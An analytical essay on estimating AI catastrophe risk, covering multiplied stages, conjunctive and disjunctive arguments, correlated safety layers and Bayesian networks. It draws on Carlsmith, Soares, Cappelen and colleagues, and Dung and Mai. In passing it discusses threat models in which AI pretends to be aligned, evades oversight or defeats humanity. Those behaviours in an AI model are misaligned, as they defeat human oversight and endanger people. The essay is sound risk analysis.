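Ignoring other routes to an outcome makes the estimate too low when a forecaster treats an optional stage as necessary. Yudkowsky did not think this had hurt Silver's forecast much, but Arbital counts it as a fault because Trump collected so many delegates that he never had to win a convention fight. Dropping the "Endgame" stage would double Silver's product to about 3%.

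The drift toward middling probabilities is easiest to see from the markets' figure. Yudkowsky worked out that it implied about a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and about an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Without a market to support them, those numbers would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who had learned that events people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time.

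Adding stages makes the distortion worse. If a claim has a true probability of 0.9 and someone splits it into 24 stages, the stages must average about 0.996 for the product to be 0.9. Few people would give estimates that high for every stage. If they assign 0.95 to each, which already sounds confident, the product is 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. Carlsmith warned of the same effect in his report. A skeptic who wants a low number can get one by adding stages, even if the estimate for each stage looks reasonable.

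### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

A recent example comes from the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who called its authors overconfident, listed five things that might stop misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance it does | Chance it doesn't | Running product |
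|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes AI safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

He thinks someone will probably build such AI because progress is fast and companies are investing trillions of dollars. The 10% covers a worldwide ban, a commercial failure, or a future in which AI never gets much beyond chatbots. He expects ordinary training to work because it rewards the behavior people want, and because today's models mostly seem friendly. If it fails, he hopes researchers will find better methods with AI's help. He also expects that an AI on its way to taking over would attempt something drastic before it was strong enough to succeed, and that the alarm would probably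 lead to a shutdown, much as Chernobyl turned countries against nuclear power. Finally, there might be no technology that could kill everyone cheaply and without conspicuous experiments.

He first put the last chance at 30%, which made the total 2.3%, but lowered that chance after learning that an ordinary PC could probably run an AI model. He does not find the result reassuring. On his numbers, a misaligned superintelligence is more likely than a car accident to kill any given person. He also estimates about an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways.

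The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He agreed that Trump was very likely to pass the later stages once he had passed the first three. But he didn't think the same was true of AI, because even if alignment has failed and nobody has had a warning, it's far from guaranteed that AI can kill everyone. He added that people often make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply when a claim needs many things to be true. A 2026 episode of the podcast Doom Debates, *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*, gives his name as Matthew Adelstein. In it, the host challenged the 2.6% figure as a possible case of the fallacy.

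### Which of Harms's objections succeed

In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms accuses the blogger of all three faults that Yudkowsky described. His most detailed complaint is that the blogger counts some evidence twice. The blogger expects better alignment methods to work partly because developers can direct a model's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behavior and penalizes other behavior. But this stage of the argument assumes that such training has already failed. Harms objects on similar grounds to two of the blogger's other reasons, that developers can train AI in many environments and that they can read its written reasoning for signs of scheming.

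This objection succeeds. Some of the blogger's reasons for the 70% still hold, such as help from AI with alignment research, but they now have to justify that figure on their own. The failure of ordinary training would also suggest that alignment is harder than he had thought. If the remaining reasons justify only 50%, his total rises from 2.6% to 4.3%.

Harms suggests merging the two alignment stages. On the blogger's numbers, the chance that developers solve the problem in at least one of them is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. Merging leaves the total unchanged, but it gives the reader a single claim to judge. Someone who accepts 70% twice but rejects 91% has given inconsistent answers. If that person estimates the merged stage at 80%, the total becomes 5.8%.

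Harms also thinks that 60% is much too high for the stage about near misses. An AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then keep the technology banned almost permanently. Using the blogger's own method, he calculates that if each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. He thinks governments are more likely to respond to a disaster by spending heavily on their own AI projects. He also points out that Chernobyl did not end nuclear power around the world.

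Using 33% would raise the blogger's total to 4.3%. But the calculation of that 33% has the same weakness that Harms criticizes. If an event is frightening enough to unite governments, people have certainly noticed it, and a world that has just defeated a rogue AI may be very willing to ban the next one. The later items should therefore get more than 80%. The list is a good reason to doubt the 60%, but it doesn't show that 33% is correct.

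For the last stage, Harms asks why a superintelligence that nobody has caught would lack money, allies or access to laboratories. The blogger's doubts about secret experiments are much weaker in that situation. But he already gives this stage 80%, so raising it to 95% brings the total to only 3.1%.

Another objection concerns the *outside view*, which means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out rather than by its details. The blogger wrote that taking the outside view on each step leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. Harms replies with the example of surviving superintelligence for a century, which requires surviving it every year. A forecaster who knows nothing about 2093 in particular might think 99% a reasonable guess for the chance of surviving that year. The same guess for all hundred years gives a survival probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves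 a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

The example shows that repeating a vague guess at every stage can push an estimate either way. It lowers the blogger's estimate, because catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail, but raises the estimate for the century, because a single bad year is enough. Both results depend mostly on how many pieces the forecaster divided the problem into. Harms is right about the method, but this doesn't show that 2.6% is too low, since the blogger also gave specific reasons for each number.

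It is fairer to apply the outside view once, to the whole question. The blogger lists estimates by people he respects, including about 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord, 20% from the researcher Carl Shulman and about a third from Eli Lifland. He also notes that the median AI expert gave about 5% in 2023, and that superforecasters usually give less than 1%. These figures fall on both sides of his 2.6%. Some may cover every kind of AI catastrophe, in which case the right comparison is his combined figure of roughly 10%.

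The stages also omit some routes to catastrophe. Harms mentions people using obedient AI for mass murder, a single rogue system defeating a world of mostly aligned ones, and AI gradually outcompeting people. The blogger's separate 8% already covers misuse, so omitting it from the 2.6% is not an error. But anyone who quotes 2.6% as his estimate of the total risk from AI understates that estimate by a factor of about four.

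The other routes could matter more than any change to the five stages. By his estimate, 97.4% of cases end safely. If 3% of those cases still ended in catastrophe by a route he had not considered, his estimate of catastrophe would rise by 2.9 percentage points, more than doubling. A very small total is always sensitive to omitted routes, because almost all the probability lies in the cases the forecaster has marked as safe.

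The following table shows the effect of these changes. The revised inputs are illustrations, not estimates by Harms.

| Change to the estimate | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Better methods work: 50% instead of 70% | 4.3% |
| Near misses lead to a shutdown: 33% instead of 60% | 4.3% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity: 5% instead of 20% | 3.1% |
| All three changes | 8.6% |
| All three, and 3% of the remaining cases end badly by other routes | 11.3% |
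| All of the above, and ordinary training works: 30% instead of 70% | 22.4% |

Correcting for faulty staging could plausibly raise the blogger's figure about fourfold, but not to near-certainty. The largest remaining disagreement is over the 70% for ordinary training. The blogger cites friendly models as evidence, but Harms thinks they only look friendly because they are too weak to do much damage, and that training on human approval teaches AI to tell people what they want to hear. He calls this the disagreement they are least likely to resolve. Because it is about evidence, it would remain even if neither of them had multiplied stages.

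Harms would replace the five stages with two, whether people build superintelligence and whether catastrophe follows if they do. The blogger's numbers then become a 90% chance that someone builds it and a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if so. Harms thinks anyone who puts the second figure below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. Using two stages leaves fewer places to make a mistake, but it would not have shown that he and the blogger disagree most about ordinary training.

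### In defense of stages

The multiplication itself is never the mistake. For any four claims,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × P(D|A and B and C).

This is the *chain rule*, a theorem of probability that extends the rule for two events. If a staged estimate comes out too low, then either one of the probabilities is too low or the outcome did not need all of the stages. A critic who says "multiple-stage fallacy" should be able to identify which of these errors the estimate makes.

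Yudkowsky went further and advised people not to reason in stages at all. Besides Silver's forecast, he cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered point by point. His probabilities were conditional, so his chance that the cryonics organization would go out of business, for example, applied to a world in which society had not collapsed. He gave a low probability to revival being too expensive because a civilization that had gotten that far would probably have cheap computers. He also looked for other routes to success and found none likely enough to matter. He admitted that his first version contained so many "other" ways to fail that they added up to a 75%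 chance of failure, and said he had since fixed this.

Kaufman agreed that updating on imagined events is difficult, so people should trust such estimates less. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example. Kaufman had given only about a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. It would be hard to find every such connection among the roughly 30 probabilities in the estimate.

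Kaufman defended the method by pointing out that businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps. Suppose 20% of an online shop's visitors open a product page, 25% of those put something in the basket, and 60% of those pay. The shop will sell to 3% of its visitors. Kaufman says such estimates do much better than guesses at the overall rate. But the comparison only partly supports him, because nobody can count worlds in which AI alignment has failed. A shop can count the customers who reach each step, so its figures already reflect that people with something in their basket are keener to buy than the average visitor.

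There is also little evidence that staged forecasts usually come out too low. Yudkowsky offered two cases he had picked himself, and the outcome of one is still unknown. Another commenter on his post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who said that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This is an anecdote, but the tournament did score forecasts for accuracy.

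Giving a single overall probability without breaking it into stages can also mislead, because it can hide how much a claim requires. Suppose someone is 95% sure that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, and agrees that this can happen only if all five of the blogger's safeguards fail. Then each safeguard can have at most a 5% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. If the five chances are equal, each can be at most about 1%. A person might have good reasons to believe that, but someone who hears only "95%" may not realize that such reasons are needed.

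### When pessimists multiply

Pessimists can make the same mistake by splitting survival into stages. In an online dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist, Doomimir, says that perhaps two dozen things will change as AI goes from being weaker than people to being too strong for them to correct. Even if developers anticipate three-quarters of the changes, he argues, some of their solutions will fail on the first try that matters. The other character, Simplicia, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If each of the 24 problems has a 0.95 chance of turning out well and the chances are independent, humanity's chance of survival is 0.29. But if the problems have a common cause, multiplying the chances as though they were independent could give a badly wrong answer.

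Suppose there is an 80% chance that good behavior learned in training carries over well to new situations, in which case each of 24 problems turns out well with probability 0.999. In the other 20% of cases it carries over poorly, and each problem turns out well with probability 0.75. The average for a single problem is about 0.95, but the chance that all 24 turn out well is 0.8 × 0.999²⁴ + 0.2 × 0.75²⁴, or about 0.78. The risk is therefore about 22%, whereas multiplying the averages would put it at 71%.

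Simplicia compares the problem to image generation. Someone could have argued that an AI would never make pictures people enjoy, because it would have to get hands, birds, composition and color right and could fail separately at each. Image generators exist, partly because those problems were not separate. One reader replied that the first generators made terrible pictures, and that developers could improve them gradually because a bad picture harms nobody. That is a fair objection to using the comparison as evidence that AI will behave well on the first critical try. But it doesn't justify multiplying probabilities across the 24 problems, because the correct result still depends on how closely those problems are connected.

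Sometimes the stages really are separate. If a rocket has 24 essential parts that fail independently, each with a 0.95 chance of working, it will fly successfully only 29% of the time. To reach a 90% success rate, engineers have to make each part about 99.6% reliable. Doomimir needs a reason to think AI is more like the rocket than the jar of jelly beans. In the dialogue, he calls Simplicia's question stupid and doesn't answer it.

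### Checks for any staged estimate

A reader can test a staged estimate, whether it points to catastrophe or to safety, with a few questions:

1. Suppose that every stage but the last two has happened, and that this was in yesterday's news. How likely is the outcome now? If the answer is far from the product of the last two numbers, as 75% was from Silver's 25%, the later stages need revising.
2. Does any reason appear under two stages? Keep it only where it still applies after the earlier stages have gone as assumed.
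3. What happens if two neighboring stages become one? A reader who gives 70% to each of two safeguards should also be willing to say that there is a 91% chance that at least one works.
4. How high would each number have to be for the opposite conclusion to be right? With 24 stages, an overall probability of 0.9 requires about 0.996 at each. If the forecaster would never write a number like that, the list can't produce a high answer, whatever the evidence.
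5. Could the outcome happen even if a stage fails? If so, the product is only a lower bound, and the other routes have to be added.
6. Is the total higher than the probability of any necessary stage? It can't be. Someone who sees a 30% chance that people will shut down dangerous AI in time, and agrees that this would prevent catastrophe, cannot put the risk above 70%.

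## Counting routes to catastrophe and routes to survival

Carlsmith's six premises and the blogger's five safeguards both make catastrophe seem to require several things to go wrong. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that survival requires several things to go right. He thinks most of the possible outcomes are ruin, and he puts the chance of ruin "in our lifetimes" above 90%. He wrote the post because people kept telling him that he seemed to think humanity would have to hit a narrow target to destroy itself.

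Soares lists about fifteen things that must go right, in three groups:

- In the world at large, there must be some way of using early AGI that prevents the world from being destroyed. A leading developer must know of it, accept it, and have time to build and align its system. That very likely means either that one developer is years ahead or that all the leading developers are cautious. Governments must not get in the way.
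- In alignment research, people must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- Inside the developer, the first team with AGI must care about alignment in the right way. The organization must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, somebody must notice the warning signs, and nobody may leak the technology.

Soares treats a single failure as enough for catastrophe because each item is a requirement. If researchers foresee nine lethal problems out of ten, the tenth still kills everyone. A correct solution doesn't help if managers choose a fake one instead. He admits that some items can compensate for others, so a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team. People might also avoid the problem, for example by making fast digital copies of human brains before anyone builds AGI.

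A commenter called titotal pointed out that the list never states that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, although the conclusion depends on it. Bensinger answered that people are bad at science compared with what is possible, because evolution never selected them for it. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which overtook 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that AI could have several advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and that any one of them would be enough to outperform us. These are reasons to accept the missing premise, but it still belongs on the list. Go is also weak evidence about a conflict in which the AI would need factories, electricity and perhaps human help.

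### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) begin *AI Survival Stories* with an argument from two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. They describe two ways each premise could be false, and a difficulty for each way.

The first premise fails if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough, a *technical plateau*. AI's continued improvement and the enormous investment it attracts count against this. The premise also fails if humanity bans the research, a *cultural plateau*. But developers are in a race, so each has a reason to continue whatever the others do. Accidents might change that, as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships. However, air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and has led to no comparable ban.

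The second premise fails if powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity (*alignment*). Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI will have such goals, because people and AI would compete for resources and control. The premise also fails if people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy them (*oversight*). But Cappelen and colleagues are asking about survival for a few thousand years, and even small yearly risks add up over that time.

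They picture the four layers as slices of Swiss cheese, a common model of accident prevention. Every slice has holes, and a disaster gets through only where the holes line up. To estimate the risk, they multiply together each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate this with five imaginary people. The four middle columns show how likely each person thinks a layer is to work if the earlier ones have failed.

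| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, but their chances of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ only by a factor of about three. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe the larger gap as a gap in the chance of survival. They also report a risk of 24% to 81% for someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

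From these examples they conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight together need at least a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%. This is a useful way to check whether an optimist's estimates are consistent, but some optimists pass. The blogger who arrived at 2.6% gave the two alignment stages alone a combined 91% chance of success. Refuting him requires an argument about alignment, because the arithmetic only shows what his risk estimate implies.

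Their estimates also concern a somewhat different event from most others. They count extinction, a population collapse lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI holds political power while leaving people a good deal of personal freedom. Many other writers would call that world an existential catastrophe.

### The same event written two ways

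In Soares's list one failure is enough for ruin, and in *AI Survival Stories* one success is enough for survival. Part of this contrast is only a matter of wording. Two rules of logic known as De Morgan's laws turn any statement with "and" into one with "or":

- "Not (A and B)" means the same as "not A, or not B".
- "Not (A or B)" means the same as "not A, and not B".

If a safe opens only when two people both turn their keys, then it stays shut when either of them refuses. Similarly, if humanity is destroyed only when all four layers fail, then it survives when at least one of them works:

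Catastrophe = no technical plateau AND no ban AND alignment fails AND oversight fails.

Survival = technical plateau OR ban OR alignment works OR oversight works.

For the moderate optimist, the first line has a probability of 0.0625 and the second 0.9375, whichever they calculate first. Carlsmith's chain and Soares's list convert in the same way. On Soares's list, survival requires every requirement to be met, or equivalently, ruin requires only one to fail.

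So it isn't informative by itself to call an argument conjunctive or disjunctive. The real question is what each item is necessary or sufficient for. If Soares and Cappelen and colleagues were describing the same items, they would contradict each other, but mostly they aren't. Soares's requirements largely spell out what it would take for alignment to work. The two lists therefore fit together:

Catastrophe = no technical plateau AND no ban AND (requirement 1 fails OR requirement 2 fails OR …) AND oversight fails.

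*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith as its example of a conjunctive model and Soares as its example of a disjunctive one, and notes that both types simplify. A real disaster might happen if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds alone.

The combined version can change an estimate. The alignment fan gives alignment a 50% chance. Suppose she then realizes that alignment requires five things to go well, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have. The chance that all five go well is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and her overall risk rises from 21.6% to 29%. The increase came from noticing requirements she had left out, not from De Morgan's laws.

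Here the choice of form affects which possibilities readers overlook. Readers of Soares's post will tend to ask what else must go right, and every answer raises their estimate of the risk. Ways to survive after a requirement has failed are easy to miss, because the list has no place for them. Two commenters suggested that the rogue AI might lose, that an early disaster might provoke a huge effort to prevent a worse one, or that AGI might be further away than Soares thinks. *AI Survival Stories* instead leads readers to look for more things that could save humanity, each of which lowers their estimate, and they can easily miss ways to die while a safeguard is working. For example, if "alignment" means that AI does what its owners want, an owner might want something terrible.

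Cappelen and colleagues prefer to start from survival because it "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics". They are right that stories of survival can be as speculative as stories of destruction, and that skeptics seldom have to tell theirs. But a burden of proof is only a rule about who must argue first, so if neither side can defend its story, we shouldn't default to either side's estimate of the probability.

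### When the items depend on one another

Suppose there are five routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens depends on how they are related. If either all five happen or none does, the chance is 10%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they are mutually exclusive, the chances add up to 50%.

Suppose four safety layers each work half the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If they always fail together, the chance is 50%. It is zero if one layer always works when another fails.

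| | Items coincide | Items independent | Items overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five 10% routes happens | 10% | 41% | 50% |
| All of four 50% layers fail | 50% | 6% | 0% |

Someone who treats dangers with a shared cause as independent will therefore overestimate the chance that at least one of them occurs. If safeguards can fail from a shared cause, the same assumption will lead them to underestimate the chance that all the safeguards fail.

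The method in *AI Survival Stories* makes each layer's probability conditional on the earlier layers failing, so it doesn't assume that the layers are independent. But a reader has to supply numbers that really are conditional. Suppose the world is equally likely to handle AI well or badly, and each layer has an 80% chance of working if the world handles AI well and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each layer then has a 50% chance of working overall. But all four fail with probability 0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 21%, more than three times the 6% for independent layers. Once three layers have failed, the world is probably handling AI badly, and the last layer has only about a 21% chance of working.

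Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to the four stories are structurally independent, but they later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Alignment and oversight each depend on fallible people and equipment, and a conflict of interest between people and AI would undermine both.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem within alignment research. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, they all fail one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together, in which case nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are relatively easy to add to current training: feedback from people, feedback from other AI systems, and using a weaker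 system to supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, so a developer who uses them together has much less than three layers of protection. One of those conditions is extreme or sudden growth in ability, because people can't reliably judge the work of an AI far beyond their own skill, and a weaker AI may be unable to supervise one that has suddenly jumped ahead. Another is AI that only pretends to be aligned.

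Other pairs look better, such as *debate* and *representation engineering*. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose an AI that is pretending. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts like honesty. It might miss an AI that is pretending but catch problems that debate would not. Dung and Mai think the two together would cover almost all of the seven conditions, if developers can combine them. They call their comparison exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about each technique, not on observed failures.

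Soares recognized that dependence was also a problem for his own argument, because his fifteen requirements are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. Solving one problem is evidence that people can solve the others. If each requirement had a 90% chance of being met and they were independent, the chance of meeting all fifteen would be 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. Correlation makes it higher. He concludes that adding more problems cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

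Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is very competent. If it is, each requirement has a 99.9% chance of being met, and otherwise each has a 70% chance. The chance of survival is then about 10%, nearly all of it from the competent case, and adding fifteen more requirements hardly changes it.

The length of the list therefore contributes little to Soares's confidence, which depends almost entirely on his judgment that people won't soon start handling AGI far better than they seem to handle other problems. He acknowledges that his argument would collapse if they did. As evidence that they won't, he cites the American government's response to COVID-19, including a ban on private testing, and the small share of AI researchers who work on alignment. This is some evidence of incompetence, but it gives little support to a figure above 90%, because one government's failures in one emergency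 are a poor guide to how developers and other governments would respond to a different threat.

The success of one safeguard can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Without an accident to prompt a ban, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one has obvious benefits and may barely affect the chance of a ban. But someone who raises their estimate that oversight will work may need to lower their estimate that a ban will happen.

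*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to the strongest models may reduce some risks but worsen others, such as the concentration of power. Suppose misuse and a seizure of power each have a 10% chance and cannot both happen. A restriction that cuts the first to 4% but raises the second to 15% lowers the total only from 20% to 19%. Someone who looked only at misuse would think the restriction had removed more than half of the danger.

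### How long lists mislead

Each route adds to the total probability of catastrophe the chance that it happens *and none of the others does*. If there are five independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the fifth adds 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6 percentage points. If the fifth can happen only when one of the others does, it adds nothing.

Cappelen and colleagues explain the point with a castaway who might be rescued by boats from two companies. If both send a boat, the rescue can be counted under either company. Her chance of rescue therefore depends on how likely the first company is to send a boat, and how likely the second is to send one if the first doesn't. Suppose each company has a 60% chance of sending a boat. Adding these gives 120%, which is impossible. If bad weather keeps both companies' boats in port, the second might have only a 20% chance of sending one when the first doesn't,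 and her chance of rescue is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68%.

Soares's list has overlaps of this kind. Four of its requirements are that a careful developer has enough time, and that its team doesn't split up and take the technology elsewhere, doesn't leak the technology, and doesn't leak the ideas behind it. The last three matter largely because a split or leak would erase the developer's lead, leaving it too little time. A reader who gives each of the four an 80% chance and multiplies gets 41%. If the 80% for "enough time" already allowed for splits and leaks, the correct chance of meeting all four may be close to 80%.

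Lists of arguments, such as the ten that the research group AI Impacts has collected, can overlap in the same way.

Weak items in a list cause a different error, because being listed beside strong ones in the same format makes them seem more credible. Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, one with a 10% chance and nine with a 1% chance each. The chance that at least one happens is about 18%. Someone who skims the list and gives every route a 5% chance gets about 40%.

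Optimists can make this mistake too. *AI Survival Stories* mentions several stranger ways to survive. God or aliens might intervene, AI might fail by luck every time it tried to destroy humanity, people might merge with AI, or hostile AI systems might keep each other in check forever. If the moderate optimist added each of these four as a new layer with a 5% chance, the risk would fall from 6.25% to about 5.1%. A fifth would bring it below 5%, the level that Cappelen and colleagues call significant. Yet few people would give divine intervention a 5% chance if asked about it separately. The paper also treats most of these stories as special cases of alignment or oversight, so adding those as new layers would count them twice.

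A weak route can also discredit the strong ones, even though showing that a 1% route is absurd lowers the total probability by less than one percentage point.

### Putting chains, alternatives and shared causes together

A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of events and conditions, can represent all of these relationships at once. Each node stands for one event or condition, and an arrow between two nodes means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists Bayesian networks alongside two engineering tools: fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes, and event trees, which follow one event forward to its possible results.

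In a small invented example, catastrophe happens if alignment and oversight both fail, or if someone misuses AI. The difficulty of alignment affects the first two:

| | If alignment is hard (50%) | If alignment is easy (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 60% | 10% |
| Oversight fails | 50% | 20% |

Misuse has a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, independently of the rest. Alignment and oversight both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16. Including misuse, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.84 × 0.95, or about 20%. Someone who ignored the shared cause would use each safeguard's average failure rate, 35%, and get about 17%.

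Unlike a list with one probability beside each item, a network can also show how new evidence changes the other probabilities. If we learn that alignment has failed, the probability that it was hard rises from 50% to 86%. Oversight is then more likely to fail too (46%, up from 35%), and the probability of catastrophe rises to about 48%.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the whole debate in this way, building on an earlier diagram by the researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The model covers the technical paths to highly capable AI, how suddenly its abilities might improve, whether training would produce systems with goals of their own, how much safety research could help, and how people might lose control. Its AND, OR and NOT nodes let both a chain of claims and a set of alternatives lead to the same outcome. One disputed claim can also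 affect several others. For example, whether advanced AI will be an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself, which affects how fast its abilities might grow.

Filling in a network's tables can take a lot of work. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A network of 20 such nodes with every possible arrow needs more than a million. If no node has more than three arrows coming in, 160 are enough, but every missing arrow assumes that two things don't affect each other directly. A modeler who leaves out arrows to save work may leave out the shared causes that were the reason for using a network.

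*Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a master's thesis on automating this work, estimates that MTAIR's approach took 200 to 400 hours of expert time per argument, and says that updating a model meant rebuilding most of it. The thesis proposes using language models to extract the structure and the numbers from written arguments. Someone would have to check the results, as the thesis's own summary of Carlsmith shows. It gives six probabilities that differ from those in his report and multiply to about 6.4%, but it states the total as 5%.

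People also have to agree on what the nodes mean. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the MTAIR team explained that asking experts when a certain kind of AI will arrive doesn't help if they understand the term differently or reject it. So the team began by asking participants to sort cards with AI terms into groups and explain their choices. The team had tried its methods only internally at that point, and it said the map might prove more valuable than the numbers. It was also unsure who should supply the numbers, because specialists know the subject but general forecasters may be better at judging probabilities.

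Simpler networks are more practical. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who together produced 75 forecasting questions about AI risk. The questions are meant to be ones whose answers should change a person's estimate of that risk. This method identifies events worth watching without trying to connect every cause to every outcome.

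*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also uses a simplified network. It can estimate the overall chance that a cyberattack succeeds, but not how likely one step of the attack is to succeed given that another has. This simplification is reasonable when only the overall chance matters. For AI catastrophe, though, people often disagree about how failures are linked. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) says researchers still need methods for identifying and modeling failures that are correlated across several AI systems.

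## How people judge chains, alternatives and detailed stories

Most people who read an argument about AI catastrophe judge how likely its conclusion is by impression, without drawing a network or multiplying probabilities. Psychologists have long studied how such impressions depart from the laws of probability, and have found that people make different errors with chains, lists and stories.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several such events. Their choices suggested that they judged a combination too much by the probability of its parts. As a result, they overestimated the probability of events that need several things to happen and underestimated the probability of events that any one of several things can cause.

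If 90% of the marbles in a bag are red, and someone draws seven times, putting the marble back each time, the chance that all seven are red is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A bet on seven reds is therefore slightly worse than a bet on a coin toss, but it looks better because each draw will very probably be red. If only 10% of the marbles are red, the chance of drawing at least one red in seven tries is about 0.52. Betting on that looks worse than betting on the coin toss, although the odds are slightly better, because any single draw probably won't be red.

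Dung's five premises resemble the bet on seven reds. If each has a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the probability that all five are true is 0.59, but a reader who judges by the individual probabilities may estimate something closer to 0.9. A list of routes to catastrophe resembles the bet on at least one red. If five independent routes each have a probability of 0.1, the probability that at least one happens is 0.41, but the same reader may estimate something closer to 0.1.

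### Details that make a claim more convincing

The probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability that B happens. People who judge it to be higher commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

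Tversky and Kahneman argue that people answered the easier question of how well each claim fitted Linda. When the researchers left out the personality sketch and called her only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the two claims correctly.

People made this mistake even when they knew the subject. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practicing doctors short case histories and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in her lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely causes partial paralysis. In a typical comparison, 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a common one as more probable than the rare symptom alone.

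Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. When doctoral students in decision science ranked eight statements about Linda, 85% made the error. The rate was 36% among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the two critical statements directly.

The experiments closest to the AI debate were about forecasts. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events that might happen the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

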